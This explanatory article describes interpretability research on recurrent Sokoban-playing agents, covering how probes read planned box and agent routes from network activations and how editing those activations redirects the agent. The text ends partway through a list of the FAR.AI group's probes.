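# Redirecting Sokoban-playing neural networks by editing their internal plans

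## The Sokoban agent and how its network can be read and edited

Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agents are neural networks that learn to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in planner. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) introduced the design and argued from the agents' play that the agents plan. Two groups later studied the internals of trained DRC networks: Bush, Chung and colleagues, mostly at the University of Cambridge, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Both groups could read upcoming moves from the network's internal numbers well before the agent made them, and could redirect the agent or a box by overwriting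 those numbers.

### The puzzle

Hiroyuki Imabayashi created Sokoban, Japanese for "warehouse keeper", in 1981. The player sees a warehouse of walls and floor squares from above and has to get every box onto a marked square, called a target, by pushing boxes but never pulling them. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square further, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves.

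Most of the difficulty comes from that last rule. To push a box left, the player has to stand on its right. A box in a corner has walls on two adjoining sides, so every push either runs into a wall or would need the player to stand inside one. Unless the corner is a target, the level is lost. A box against a long wall can slide along it but never leave it, so the level is also lost if no target lies along that wall. Researchers call a position from which the level can no longer be solved a deadlock. Some deadlocks are much harder to see. For example, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns an immediate reward but may block the only corridor to the other three targets.

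In 1997 Culberson proved that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. The proof turns any computer with a finite tape, together with its input, into a Sokoban level that has a solution exactly when the computer halts and accepts. Deciding whether a level is solvable is therefore as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, and no known method solves all such problems in polynomial time.

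The theorem is about boards of unlimited size, though, and DRC agents play on small ones. Four boxes and a player can be arranged on an empty 8x8 floor in about 38 million ways, which a computer can easily search. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a standard search program (A\*) that took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level. The task is hard for the network because it must solve levels it has never seen, with a small fixed amount of computation per move and a limit of about 120 moves.

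The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that DeepMind released alongside the 2019 paper. Each has four boxes and four targets on a 10x10 grid whose outer ring is always wall, leaving 8x8 squares to play on. Boxoban comes in three grades:

- *Unfiltered* levels come straight from a random generator. DeepMind's *Boxoban Sokoban levels* has 900,000 of them for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.
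- *Medium* levels (450,000 for training, 50,000 for validation) are ones that a small network failed. Guez and colleagues trained a one-layer DRC, wiped its memory at every step, got it to solve about 95% of unfiltered levels, and then kept only fresh levels that it could not solve in ten attempts.
- *Hard* levels, 3,332 of them, are medium levels that a full-sized DRC also failed ten times, after training on the easier grades to a success rate of around 85%.

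"Hard" Boxoban levels are therefore those that are hard for a network of the same family as the ones under study. The label does not directly measure solution length or difficulty for human players. The grades also overlap somewhat, because the unfiltered set still contains difficult levels.

### Learning without a model of the game

The agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each step the network receives the board as input, makes a move and gets a numerical reward, and training adjusts its weights to increase the total reward. Putting a box on a target gives +1, pushing one off a target gives −1, and finishing the level gives +10. Every step also carries a small penalty, which was 0.1 for the FAR.AI agent and 0.01 for the agents trained by Guez and colleagues and the Cambridge group. Over a full 120-step episode, the penalty adds up to 12 for the FAR.AI agent and 1.2 for the others,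 so extra steps lowered the FAR.AI agent's total reward much more.

At each step the network puts out a policy $\pi$, which is a probability for each possible move, and a value $v$, its estimate of the reward still to come. What the value should match is the discounted return

$$G_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t} R_{t'}$$

where $R_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$ and $\gamma$ is 0.97 for all these agents. A finishing bonus fifty steps away therefore counts for about 2.2 of its 10 points. Training nudges the weights in proportion to $(G_t - v_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t)$. A move that turned out better than the value estimate becomes more likely in similar positions, and a move that turned out worse becomes less likely.

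This procedure is called "model-free" because it does not require the network to predict what the board will look like after a move. Planning is usually defined in the field as deliberation with a model, in which the agent simulates possible moves, compares where they lead and picks the best. MuZero, a well-known DeepMind agent, does this with a learned simulator and a hand-written tree search. A model-free agent has no simulator to query, so the natural guess is that it learns a very large set of reflexes, which made planning a surprising thing to look for here. Researchers who wanted planning from model-free training had generally built the structure of a planning algorithm into the network, as a search tree, a forward simulation or a dynamic programme.

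Guez and colleagues left that structure out. They also declined to define planning by its mechanism, arguing that a definition should not exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly just because it does no explicit look-ahead. They proposed to judge by behaviour and named three signs of planning.

A planner should be able to handle new situations. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3), the study's best all-round agent, solved 99% of unseen unfiltered levels. Networks with built-in planning structure did much worse under the same conditions: 84% for I2A (forward simulation), 57% for ATreeC (search trees) and 56% for value iteration networks (dynamic programming). When DRC(3,3) was trained on boards with four boxes and tested on boards with seven, its solve rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points.

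A planner should also need few training examples, because the rules of a game are easier to learn than the right move for every position. When Guez and colleagues cut the training set to 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while the smaller DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. Extra time to compute before acting should also help a planner, and the DRC agents solved about 5% more medium levels when the experimenters held them still for a few steps at the start.

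The 99% result is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, since an ordinary image-processing network with no memory reached 92% and a larger one (a ResNet) reached 96%. Good pattern recognition is evidently enough to solve most unfiltered levels. The seven-box result and the gain from waiting are stronger evidence because they are harder to explain that way. Explicit search still solved more of the hard levels. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them in ten hours, while a nine-layer DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

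Still, Bush and colleagues note that all such behaviour could come from complicated learned rules of thumb that happen to look like planning in this game. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* cannot exclude this because it set aside the question of mechanism from the start. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is also careful, crediting the 2019 paper with showing "planning-like computations". Further progress on the question requires examining the network's internals.

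### One move, step by step

In DRC(D,N), D is the number of recurrent layers and N is the number of times the network runs them per move, so DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs them three times per move. A layer is "recurrent" if it keeps a memory. Each layer here is a ConvLSTM, whose memory consists of two sets of numbers, a cell state $c$ and a hidden state $h$. The Cambridge group writes $g$ for the cell state. A single move in the FAR.AI agent goes as follows.

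1. An encoder turns the picture of the board into 32 grids of numbers, each the size of the board. It consists of two convolutions, operations that compute each output square from a small patch of input squares using the same weights everywhere. Each grid is a channel.
2. The bottom layer takes in the encoded board, its own hidden state from the previous pass, and the hidden state of the *top* layer from the previous pass. This last input is the top-down connection. From these it computes a new cell state and a new hidden state, again with 32 channels each.
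3. The middle layer does the same, reading the fresh hidden state of the layer below in place of the top-down input. Then the top layer does likewise. One pass through all three layers is a tick.
4. Two more ticks follow, with the same weights and the same board. The network has now applied nine layers in sequence.
5. The output layers flatten the top layer's hidden state into a list of 3,200 numbers, feed it to 256 units, and from those compute a score for each move and the value estimate.

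When the next board arrives, the layers continue from their state at the end of the last tick, so anything the network has computed about later moves can carry over.

Each layer also receives two smaller inputs. The first speeds up communication across the board, since a convolution with a 3x3 filter covers only neighbouring squares and information from the far side would take several ticks to arrive. Each layer takes the mean and the maximum of each of its channels over the whole board, mixes them linearly, and receives the result at every square on the next tick. The designers call this pool-and-inject. The second input is a channel that marks the board's edge with ones. Neither the pooling nor the top-down connection was essential. Without pooling, the agent learned more slowly but ended up equally good. Without the top-down connection, its results varied more and were slightly worse.

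Layers and ticks can partly substitute for each other. Guez and colleagues found that an agent with nine layers and one tick started more slowly but reached a similar final score, while one with one layer and nine ticks did worse. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports a related tradeoff in newer and wider ConvLSTM agents. A four-layer model's decoded plan was more complete at the start of a level than a two-layer model's, but the two-layer model's plan caught up over the next few moves, and the model solved nearly as many levels.

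### What the gates do

Inside a layer, four gates decide what changes. Write $e$ for the encoded board, $h_{d-1}^{n}$ for the hidden state of the layer below on the current tick $n$, and $h_d^{n-1}$ for the layer's own hidden state one tick earlier. For each gate $q$ among $i, j, f, o$ the layer computes a weighted sum,

$$z_q = W_{qe} * e + W_{q1} * h_{d-1}^{n} + W_{q2} * h_d^{n-1} + b_q$$

and then

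$$i = \tanh(z_i), \quad j = \sigma(z_j), \quad f = \sigma(z_f), \quad o = \tanh(z_o)$$

$$c_d^{n} = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + i \odot j, \qquad h_d^{n} = o \odot \tanh(c_d^{n})$$

Here $*$ is convolution, $\odot$ multiplies two grids square by square, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ maps it into the range −1 to 1. For the bottom layer, the top layer's hidden state from the previous tick replaces $h_{d-1}^{n}$. The pooled and edge inputs are left out for brevity.

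The new content is $i$, and $j$ sets how much of it enters the cell state. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old cell state to keep. The output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell state passes to other parts of the network. Suppose that on one square the old cell value is 0.5, with $f = 0.9$, $i = 0.8$ and $j = 0.5$. The new cell value is 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. The hidden value is then about 0.69 if $o = 1$, and about −0.69 if $o = -1$. The sign can change only because the FAR.AI agent uses $\tanh$ for its output gate. The original design uses $\sigma$, which can shrink a value but not reverse its sign.

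Some gates matter much more than others. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) replaced one component at a time with its average value, on the first tick of every step and in all layers. Replacing the forget gate reduced the FAR.AI agent's performance by 2.66%, and replacing the cell state reduced it by about 21%. Replacing $i$, $j$, $o$ or the hidden state $h$ left the agent unable to solve any level. So this agent carries its memory mainly through $h$ and the weights $W_{q2}$, and rather little through the cell state, the part of an LSTM meant for memory. The Cambridge group reads and edits the cell state of its own agent.

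### A place for every square

All the experiments rely on the convolutions keeping the size of the board. Each channel therefore has exactly one number per square, and the number at row 3, column 5 depends mainly on what is at and around that square. The weights are the same everywhere, so a filter whose only non-zero weight is on the left-hand neighbour copies any pattern one square to the right, wherever it is on the board. Through 3x3 filters, information can travel one square per layer, or nine squares per move. The pooled summary reaches the whole board at once, but it is the same at every square and so cannot indicate where anything is.

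An ordinary LSTM flattens the board into one long list and has no such layout. The one Guez and colleagues tested solved 74% of unfiltered levels, while the DRC with the same number of layers and ticks solved 99%.

The network's design allows each position in the cell state to represent the matching board square, but training may not produce that alignment. Bush and colleagues tested for it by predicting the agent's future moves at a square, first from the 32 cell-state numbers at that square alone and then from the full 3x3 patch around it. Using the patch improved the predictions only slightly. The alignment is less exact in the FAR.AI agent. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2025 that many of its channels are offset by a square or two from the board they describe, so they had to work out each channel's shift before reading it.

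### Reading the state, and changing it

The experimenters read the network with a probe, a simple linear model trained to recover a chosen fact from the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). For Sokoban, the most useful fact is whether the agent will push a box off a given square later in the episode and, if so, in which direction the next such push will go. The five possible answers are the four directions and "never". Probes can also be trained on the equivalent fact about the agent's own movement. The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the experimenters can fill them in only after the episode ends. Together, the answers for all squares form a map of arrows, and where the arrows join into routes from boxes to targets, one can read off a plan.

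For each possible answer, the probe has a list of weights $p$. It multiplies these by the activations $h$ at the square, adds up the products to get a score $h \cdot p$, and picks the answer with the highest score. The probe for the Cambridge agent has just 160 weights, 32 for each answer, so it can do little to solve the puzzle by itself. The Cambridge group also trained the same sort of probe on the raw board. That probe did far worse, so the information must come from the network's computation.

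An accurate probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a network has only two numbers at a square, $a$ and $b$, and both are 1 when the agent is about to push the box right and −1 otherwise. The output layers read $a$, and nothing reads $b$. Probes on $a$ and $b$ will both predict the push perfectly, so recorded play can't show which number the network uses. Editing the numbers during play can, because setting $a$ to −1 stops the agent from pushing the box right, while setting $b$ to −1 has no effect.

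In practice nobody knows in advance which numbers matter, so the edit follows the probe. Say the probe for "right" has weights $p = (1, 1)$ and the state is $h = (-1, -1)$, for a score of −2. To push the score up to a chosen level $\alpha$ while disturbing the activations as little as possible, Taufeeque and colleagues use

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

With $\alpha = 2$ this gives $h' = (1, 1)$, the state that normally comes before a push to the right. If the box now goes right, the direction the probe found has a causal effect on behaviour. The simpler method is to add $p$ itself, which here gives $(0, 0)$ and a score of zero, favouring neither outcome. The size of the edit has to be chosen carefully, because too small an edit changes nothing, and with too large an edit the FAR.AI agent began to move at random.

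A change in behaviour alone does not show that the network uses the information a probe reads, because a random change to the activations will also make an agent act differently. The edit has to produce the move that the probe's label names, and do so more often than an edit along a random direction, a control that Bush and colleagues ran. A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the network may not use the information, or the experimenter may have changed one copy of it and left others intact at other squares or in other layers. Researchers can also read plans without probes. In the FAR.AI agent, some single channels, called path channels, show planned moves directly.

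### Two agents

Both groups trained a DRC(3,3) on the 900,000 unfiltered Boxoban levels, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author in both groups. But the networks are different, so their success rates should not be pooled. The FAR.AI agent trained for eight times as long, with a step penalty ten times as large. Only the Cambridge agent has an action for standing still. The largest difference is in the levels where the groups made their edits. The Cambridge group used small, purpose-built levels with a clear alternative route, while the FAR.AI group made its probe edits on Boxoban's hard set, which consists of levels that an earlier DRC had failed ten times.

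| | Cambridge agent | FAR.AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Studied by | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
| Input | 8x8 board; seven on/off numbers per square, one for each thing the square can hold | 10x10 board including the outer wall; one coloured pixel per square |
| Moves | Four directions, or stay put | Four directions |
| Charge per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Training length | 250 million steps | 2.003 billion steps |
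| Test levels | Unfiltered levels (97.3% solved); samples of 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard; purpose-built levels for edits | 1,000 unfiltered, 50,000 medium, and the hard set, which also served for the probe edits |

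## Steering the agent onto a longer route with probe directions

Training rewarded the Cambridge agent for solving levels, whether or not it planned, so Bush and colleagues had to start with a guess about what a plan inside the network would consist of. They defined planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result. The agent could predict those consequences by any method, so a network without an explicit model of the game could count as planning.

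### Two labels for every square

What happens on a Sokoban square depends mostly on what is next to it, so Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square. They proposed two labels, which they call concepts:

- *Agent Approach Direction* is the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, if it does so again before the episode ends.
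- *Box Push Direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

Each label has five possible values, or classes: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT and NEVER. (Their text at one point defines the agent's label by the side the agent comes from, but their diagrams and edits go by the direction of movement, as does the example below.)

In this example, the room is a three-by-three grid of squares surrounded by walls. The agent starts at the left end of the middle row, a box is in the centre, and the only target is in the top right corner. The shortest solution takes four moves. The agent pushes the box right, walks down and then right to get underneath it, and pushes it up onto the target. Before the first move, the squares have the following labels, with a dash where both are NEVER.

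| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | – | – | – (target) |
| Middle row | – (agent) | agent RIGHT, box RIGHT (box) | agent UP, box UP |
| Bottom row | – | agent DOWN, box NEVER | agent RIGHT, box NEVER |

The agent's square is labelled NEVER because the agent does not return to it. Both of the target's labels are NEVER because the box stays there and the agent never steps on it. After the first push, the agent is in the centre square, and both of that square's labels change to NEVER because the agent will not return and no other box will leave it. The rest of the table stays the same.

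The labels show where the agent will turn, but not at which step. If a route crosses itself, the label on the shared square covers only the next crossing and changes once that crossing is over.

The agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square in the same direction, so the agent and box labels agree on the two squares that the box leaves. This is why Bush and colleagues recorded how the agent arrives at a square but how boxes leave it. They also tried recording how the agent leaves and how boxes arrive. Single-square probes predicted the agent's exits moderately less well than its arrivals, and the boxes' arrivals slightly less well than their exits. When the probes had to predict only whether the agent or a box would use the square again, without the direction, their scores rose only a little. The cell state evidently contains the directions as well as the squares.

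The agent could also store its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up. To test this, Bush and colleagues trained probes on the entire cell state of a layer to predict the agent's moves one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the smallest square-by-square probe, yet they did only a little better than probes given the raw board. This suggests that the agent doesn't store a list of moves, or at least not one that a linear probe can read.

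### How well the probes predict

For each layer and each label, Bush and colleagues trained two sizes of probe. The 1x1 probe has 160 weights and reads only the square whose label it predicts. The 3x3 probe has 1,440 weights and also reads the eight surrounding squares. Both read the cell state after the last of the three ticks. The training data came from 3,000 episodes on unfiltered training levels (about 107,000 board positions), and the test data came from 1,000 episodes on unfiltered validation levels (about 26,000 positions). They trained every probe five times from different starting weights, and trained baseline probes of the same two sizes on the raw board.

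Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here, because the agent never visits most squares again and pushes boxes off even fewer. Suppose the right answer is NEVER on 90 squares out of 100. A probe that always answers NEVER is 90% accurate and has learned nothing about the plan. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead. For each class, precision $P$ is the share of the probe's answers of that class that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of the squares truly in that class that the probe finds. The F1 score combines them as

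$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over the five classes, so that UP counts for as much as NEVER. The probe that always answers NEVER has an F1 of 0.95 on NEVER and 0 on the four directions, for a macro F1 of only 0.19.

Averaging the class scores that Bush and colleagues report gives these macro F1 values:

| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
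| Agent Approach Direction, 1x1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent Approach Direction, 3x3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box Push Direction, 1x1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box Push Direction, 3x3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The 1x1 probe on the raw board does barely better than always predicting NEVER. It never correctly predicts UP, DOWN or LEFT, which is unsurprising, since its only input is whether the square holds a wall, a box, the agent, a target or nothing. The same probe on the cell state does well on every class. For example, its precision for UP pushes at layer 3 is 0.86 and its recall is 0.91.

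Adding the neighbouring squares doubles the raw-board scores but adds only 0.01 to 0.08 to the other scores. The box scores at layer 2 fit well with Bush and colleagues' conclusion that each label is stored at the matching position of the cell state. But at layers 1 and 3, adding the neighbours closes about half the remaining gap to a perfect box score, so some of the information there seems to be stored one square away.

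The scores measure how well a probe predicts what the agent goes on to do, even when the agent makes a mistake, so a probe gets full credit for predicting a push that ruins the level. The probes were scored on ordinary Boxoban levels, although Taufeeque and colleagues write that the Cambridge probes were evaluated on simple toy levels. The purpose-built levels were used for the edits and for most of the pictures of plans forming.

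### Routes that grow and change

The probe's predictions for all 64 squares, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly join into routes. Box arrows run from particular boxes to particular targets, and often form a complete solution very early in the episode. At layer 3, the 1x1 probe predicts no direction or the wrong one for about 15% of the squares that a box will leave, so a route of eight pushes has on average about one missing or wrong arrow. The box routes contain far fewer mistakes than the agent's own path, where most errors are in the walking between pushes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent plans mainly by connecting boxes to targets and then adds the walking this requires.

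Decoding the cell state after each step or tick shows the routes forming. Some grow forward from a box towards a target, while others grow backward from a target. In one level, the route from the bottom right box grew forward until it met a route growing back from the top right target. In another, a route grew back from the lower right target and reached its box between the first and the fifth tick. If a route grows from both ends at one square per tick each, a gap of ten squares closes in five ticks instead of ten.

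Convolutions also let the network extend the routes of different boxes within the same tick, whereas a conventional search program usually extends one candidate at a time. Bush and colleagues compare the whole process to a parallel bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time.

Some early routes are later replaced. In one level, the shortest route to the central target took the upper left box down into a corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor, preventing the agent from getting to the left of the box to push it along and from reaching another box and target beyond. After the first tick, the arrows followed this route anyway. Over the following ticks, arrows along a longer route that avoided the corridor replaced them.

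Conflicts between boxes produced similar changes. In another level, the arrows led both the upper left and lower left boxes to the same target for the first three ticks. The upper left box could reach only that target. Over the fourth and fifth ticks, the lower left box's route switched to a target at the top right.

Bush and colleagues also changed the board during play. In five levels they added a wall across a planned route, and in all five the arrows shifted to a new route around it. In five others they removed a wall to open a shortcut, and the arrows switched to it in three. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop improving them. When they took the agent off the board, routes between boxes and targets still formed, though in some levels they later faded for unknown reasons.

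Bush and colleagues read the replaced routes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. They chose the examples, usually five for each pattern, from levels designed to make the pattern visible, so the examples show what the network can do but not how often it does so on ordinary levels. A network that compares whole routes and picks the better one would produce such pictures, but so might one with local rules that erase any arrow leading into a dead end. Only edits can show whether the arrows affect the agent's moves.

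### Adding a probe's weights to the cell state

Bush and colleagues used the simpler kind of edit, which adds the 1x1 probe's weights $w_k$ for the wanted class $k$ to the cell state $g$ at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The probe's score for that class, $\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$, then becomes

$$\ell_k' = w_k \cdot (g + w_k) = w_k \cdot g + w_k \cdot w_k = \ell_k + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

The score of class $k$ always rises by $\lVert w_k \rVert^2$, whatever the state was before. The score of each other class $j$ changes by $w_j \cdot w_k$, so the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ grows by $\lVert w_k \rVert^2 - w_j \cdot w_k$.

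This growth may not be enough to change the probe's answer. Suppose the cell state has two numbers, $g = (3, 1)$, with $w_{\text{NEVER}} = (2, 0)$ and $w_{\text{RIGHT}} = (0, 1)$. NEVER scores 6 and RIGHT scores 1. Adding $w_{\text{RIGHT}}$ gives $(3, 2)$, which raises RIGHT's score to 2, still below NEVER's 6. Adding six times $w_{\text{RIGHT}}$ gives $(3, 7)$, and RIGHT wins by 7 to 6. The multiplier, $\alpha$, is the strength of the edit, and it was 1 in the main experiments. Taufeeque and colleagues say their own method, which raises the score to a chosen level, is more precise.

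Repeating an edit can make it stronger than the formula suggests, because the cell state carries over from step to step. If the forget gate kept 90% of the old value at each tick, 73% of one step's addition would remain when the next arrived three ticks later. An edit repeated at every step would then build up towards 3.7 times its original size. This figure is only illustrative, because the real gates vary across squares and over time, but the buildup matters for the experiments below, where some edits continued for the whole episode.

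### One long route and one short

Editing the agent's plan requires a level with two workable plans, so Bush and colleagues built two sets of such levels. In both sets, the agent takes the shorter route when left alone, and the researchers tried to make it solve the level by the longer one.

In *Agent-Shortcut* levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short path or a long one. To steer it onto the long path, the experimenters added the NEVER weights of the Agent Approach Direction probe to every square of the short path at every step of the episode. At the first square of the long path, they added the probe's weights for the direction in which the agent would enter it (DOWN in the example level), and stopped once the agent stepped onto that square. The edit did not mark the rest of the long path, which the agent still had to follow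 to reach the boxes and solve the puzzle.

In *Box-Shortcut* levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. The experimenters used weights from the Box Push Direction probe to steer the agent onto the long route. At every step, they added the weights for NEVER along the short route. At the square where the fourth box starts, they added the weights for the direction of the first push on the long route (RIGHT in their illustration) until the agent pushed the box off that square. The edit therefore specified only one push. The agent had to walk to the correct side of the box to make that push, then work out every later push and every walk around the box for itself.

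In slides for a talk on the work, Bush and colleagues say that the direction weights encourage the agent to step onto certain squares and the NEVER weights encourage it to avoid others.

They designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each by rotating and reflecting it, for 200 levels per type. A route that starts with a push to the right in one version starts with a push up, down or left in others, so the versions together test the weights for all four directions. The 200 levels are not independent, though, because each set of eight shares the same underlying layout.

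An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, the experimenters made the same edits with weights from untrained, randomly initialised probes, scaled to about the same length as the trained ones. These edits disturbed the same squares at the same times and by about the same amount, but in arbitrary directions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the success rate across five trained probes and across five random ones.

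| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut, trained | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

### Why random edits sometimes work

Random edits steered the agent onto the long path around 30% of the time in Agent-Shortcut levels, even though the agent takes the short route when left alone. Success rates varied widely among the five random probes. A mean of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points is possible only if at least one probe succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels.

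These levels probably make it easy to succeed by accident. There are only two routes to the boxes, and the edit changes every square of the short one. A disturbance in almost any direction might keep the network from completing a path there, leaving only the long route. A particular random list of weights may also, by chance, point partly towards or away from the trained NEVER weights, although on average such lists have no component along them.

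A further experiment fits this explanation. When Bush and colleagues edited only the long route, success fell in both types of level, but much more in Agent-Shortcut levels. So success in those levels depends heavily on blocking the short route, the part of the edit that a random disturbance can most easily imitate. The trained probes still have a clear advantage, since all five worked nearly every time at every layer, while the random ones worked inconsistently.

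The contrast between trained and random edits is most convincing for boxes at layer 3. Trained edits succeeded 80.6% of the time there, which is lower than every rate for trained Agent-Shortcut edits, but random edits almost never got the fourth box to its target by the long route. An edit that only disrupts the short route still leaves the agent to carry out a detour of several pushes. The evidence is much weaker at layer 1, where trained edits succeeded 56.2% of the time and random edits 31.5%.

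It is less clear why box edits work less well overall and improve from layer to layer. One possible reason is that all three layers hold a copy of the plan and each edit changes only one copy. A change in layer 1 has to pass through two unedited layers before it reaches the output, while layer 3 feeds the output directly. This can be only part of the answer, because agent edits at layer 1 succeeded 94.6% of the time. Box edits also demand more of the agent, which has to get to the correct side of the box before it can make the first push of the new route. Probe accuracy does not explain the improvement across layers, because the box probe is most accurate at layer 2 and the edits work best at layer 3.

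### Does the agent replan, or is it only kept off the short route?

The experimenters renewed the NEVER edits along the short route at every step, much like adding a wall there to the network's representation of the level but not to the level itself. An agent with no plan might then end up on the long route simply because the edits made each move towards the short one less likely.

To see what happened to the plan, Bush and colleagues decoded the cell state again four steps into edited episodes. The arrows followed the long route instead of the short one they followed without the edit.

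The edit was almost bound to remove most arrows from the short route, because the experimenters added the NEVER weights there at layer 3 and then read layer 3 with the same kind of probe. The arrows further along the long route are much more informative. The experimenters edited only the first square of that route, so the network must have produced the connected arrows on later squares itself. Those arrows also match the moves that the agent went on to make. This is good evidence that the edit changed the plan as well as the next move. However, it comes from a set of illustrated levels, and Bush and colleagues don't report how often the decoded plan switched across all 200 levels.

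When the experimenters edited only the long route, and so suppressed nothing, the box edits lost much less of their success than the agent edits did. Bush and colleagues infer that the network plans the two kinds of movement differently. It relies more on avoiding squares marked NEVER when planning the agent's path, and more on extending the route from squares that have a direction when planning a box's path.

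In the FAR.AI agent, Taufeeque and colleagues found that once they stopped forcing an inferior plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. If the Cambridge agent behaves the same way, it would keep to the long route only while the short one was suppressed, or once it had gone too far to turn back. That would still be replanning, because the network would work out a route that fits the altered state, but the edit would not have given the agent a lasting preference for the long route.

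### Stronger edits and more squares

Bush and colleagues also varied the strength $\alpha$ and the number of squares on the long route that received a direction, from zero to three. When two squares received one, they were the first two that the agent would step onto, or the first two that the box would leave.

Success was highest at intermediate strengths. Bush and colleagues think that very strong edits pushed the activations outside the range the network produces in normal play, so later computations no longer worked properly. Marking more squares of the long route helped when the strength $\alpha$ was low but made things worse when it was high, presumably because each extra square added to a disturbance that was already too large.

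Success dropped once the edits became too large. This suggests that the agent doesn't just fall back on the long route whenever its computation is disrupted, since stronger edits should then have produced that route more reliably.

### Edits that help the agent

All the edits so far made the agent play worse than it would have without them. To look for edits that would improve its play, Bush and colleagues built 200 *Cutoff* levels, again from 25 designs in eight orientations. Each level has a corridor with a target on its entrance square and a box next to that target. A second box and target are at the far end. The agent starts close to the first box. Pushing this box onto the target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable. The agent has to push the box out of the way, enter the corridor and deal with the far box first.

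Left alone, the agent solved none of the 200 levels. It solved the great majority when the experimenters made it stand still for a few steps before acting, so the network is able to find the solution but does not find it in time. The aim of the edits was to supply what the extra computation would have provided. There were three versions, each repeated at every tick until the agent had moved the first box:

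- The *Agent-Only* edit marked the entrance square with the direction in which the agent would step into the corridor.
- The *Box-Only* edit marked the first box's square with a push that would take it out of the way.
- The *Agent-and-Box* edit did both.

With these edits, the agent solved levels that it had always failed. A random edit can also help if it delays the push that makes a level unsolvable, because the network then has a few more ticks to compute, and in these levels extra ticks alone are often enough. To show that the probe directions themselves helped, the agent must solve more levels with them than with random weights.

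At layer 2 the Agent-Only edit was highly successful, while the Box-Only edit did no better than random weights. At layer 3 the Box-Only edit was much more successful than the Agent-Only edit.

The Agent-Only result at layer 2 is more revealing because the edit marks only that the agent will later walk onto the entrance square, and adds nothing about the box. A box on that square would block the agent, so for the agent to solve the level, something in the network has to turn this mark into a different push for the box beside the square. Bush and colleagues propose that the network detects such conflicts between planned movements in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3. If so, marking the agent's path at layer 3 would be too late to redirect the box, but marking the push itself would still work.

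## Changing single planned moves on hard levels

The Cambridge edits worked on small levels built around a choice between two routes, and many of them covered several squares for many steps. They did not show whether an experimenter can change a single planned move on a level not designed for the purpose. The FAR.AI group tested this on its own agent. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) first described how that agent plays. Later versions of the paper, written by a larger group, revised up to May 2025 and retitled *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, added the probes and edits.

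### Prediction and control

The FAR.AI group says that a network *causally represents* a plan if an observer can predict the agent's future actions from the network's activations, and if changing those activations changes the actions to match.

This definition is weaker than the one Bush and colleagues used, which also required the agent to evaluate its possible actions by predicting their consequences. A network that produced one route without evaluating any others, and then followed it, would causally represent a plan in the FAR.AI sense. The edits can therefore show that the stored route guides the agent, but not how the network chose that route.

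The group trained its probes and made its main edits on Boxoban's hard set. Purpose-built levels are designed so that the experimenters know a second good route exists, but on a hard level four boxes can get in each other's way, and a push in a different direction is often useless or disastrous. Even without edits, the agent solves only 42.8% of these levels, compared with 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels. An edit counted as a success if it produced the requested move, whether or not the agent went on to solve the level.

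### Four probes

A map of box pushes leaves out some of what the agent needs to know. It doesn't say which box to move first, or how the agent should get from where it stands to that box. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues therefore trained four main probes:

- The *box-directions* probe predicts, for each square, the direction in which a box will next leave it. It reached an F1 score of 86.4%.
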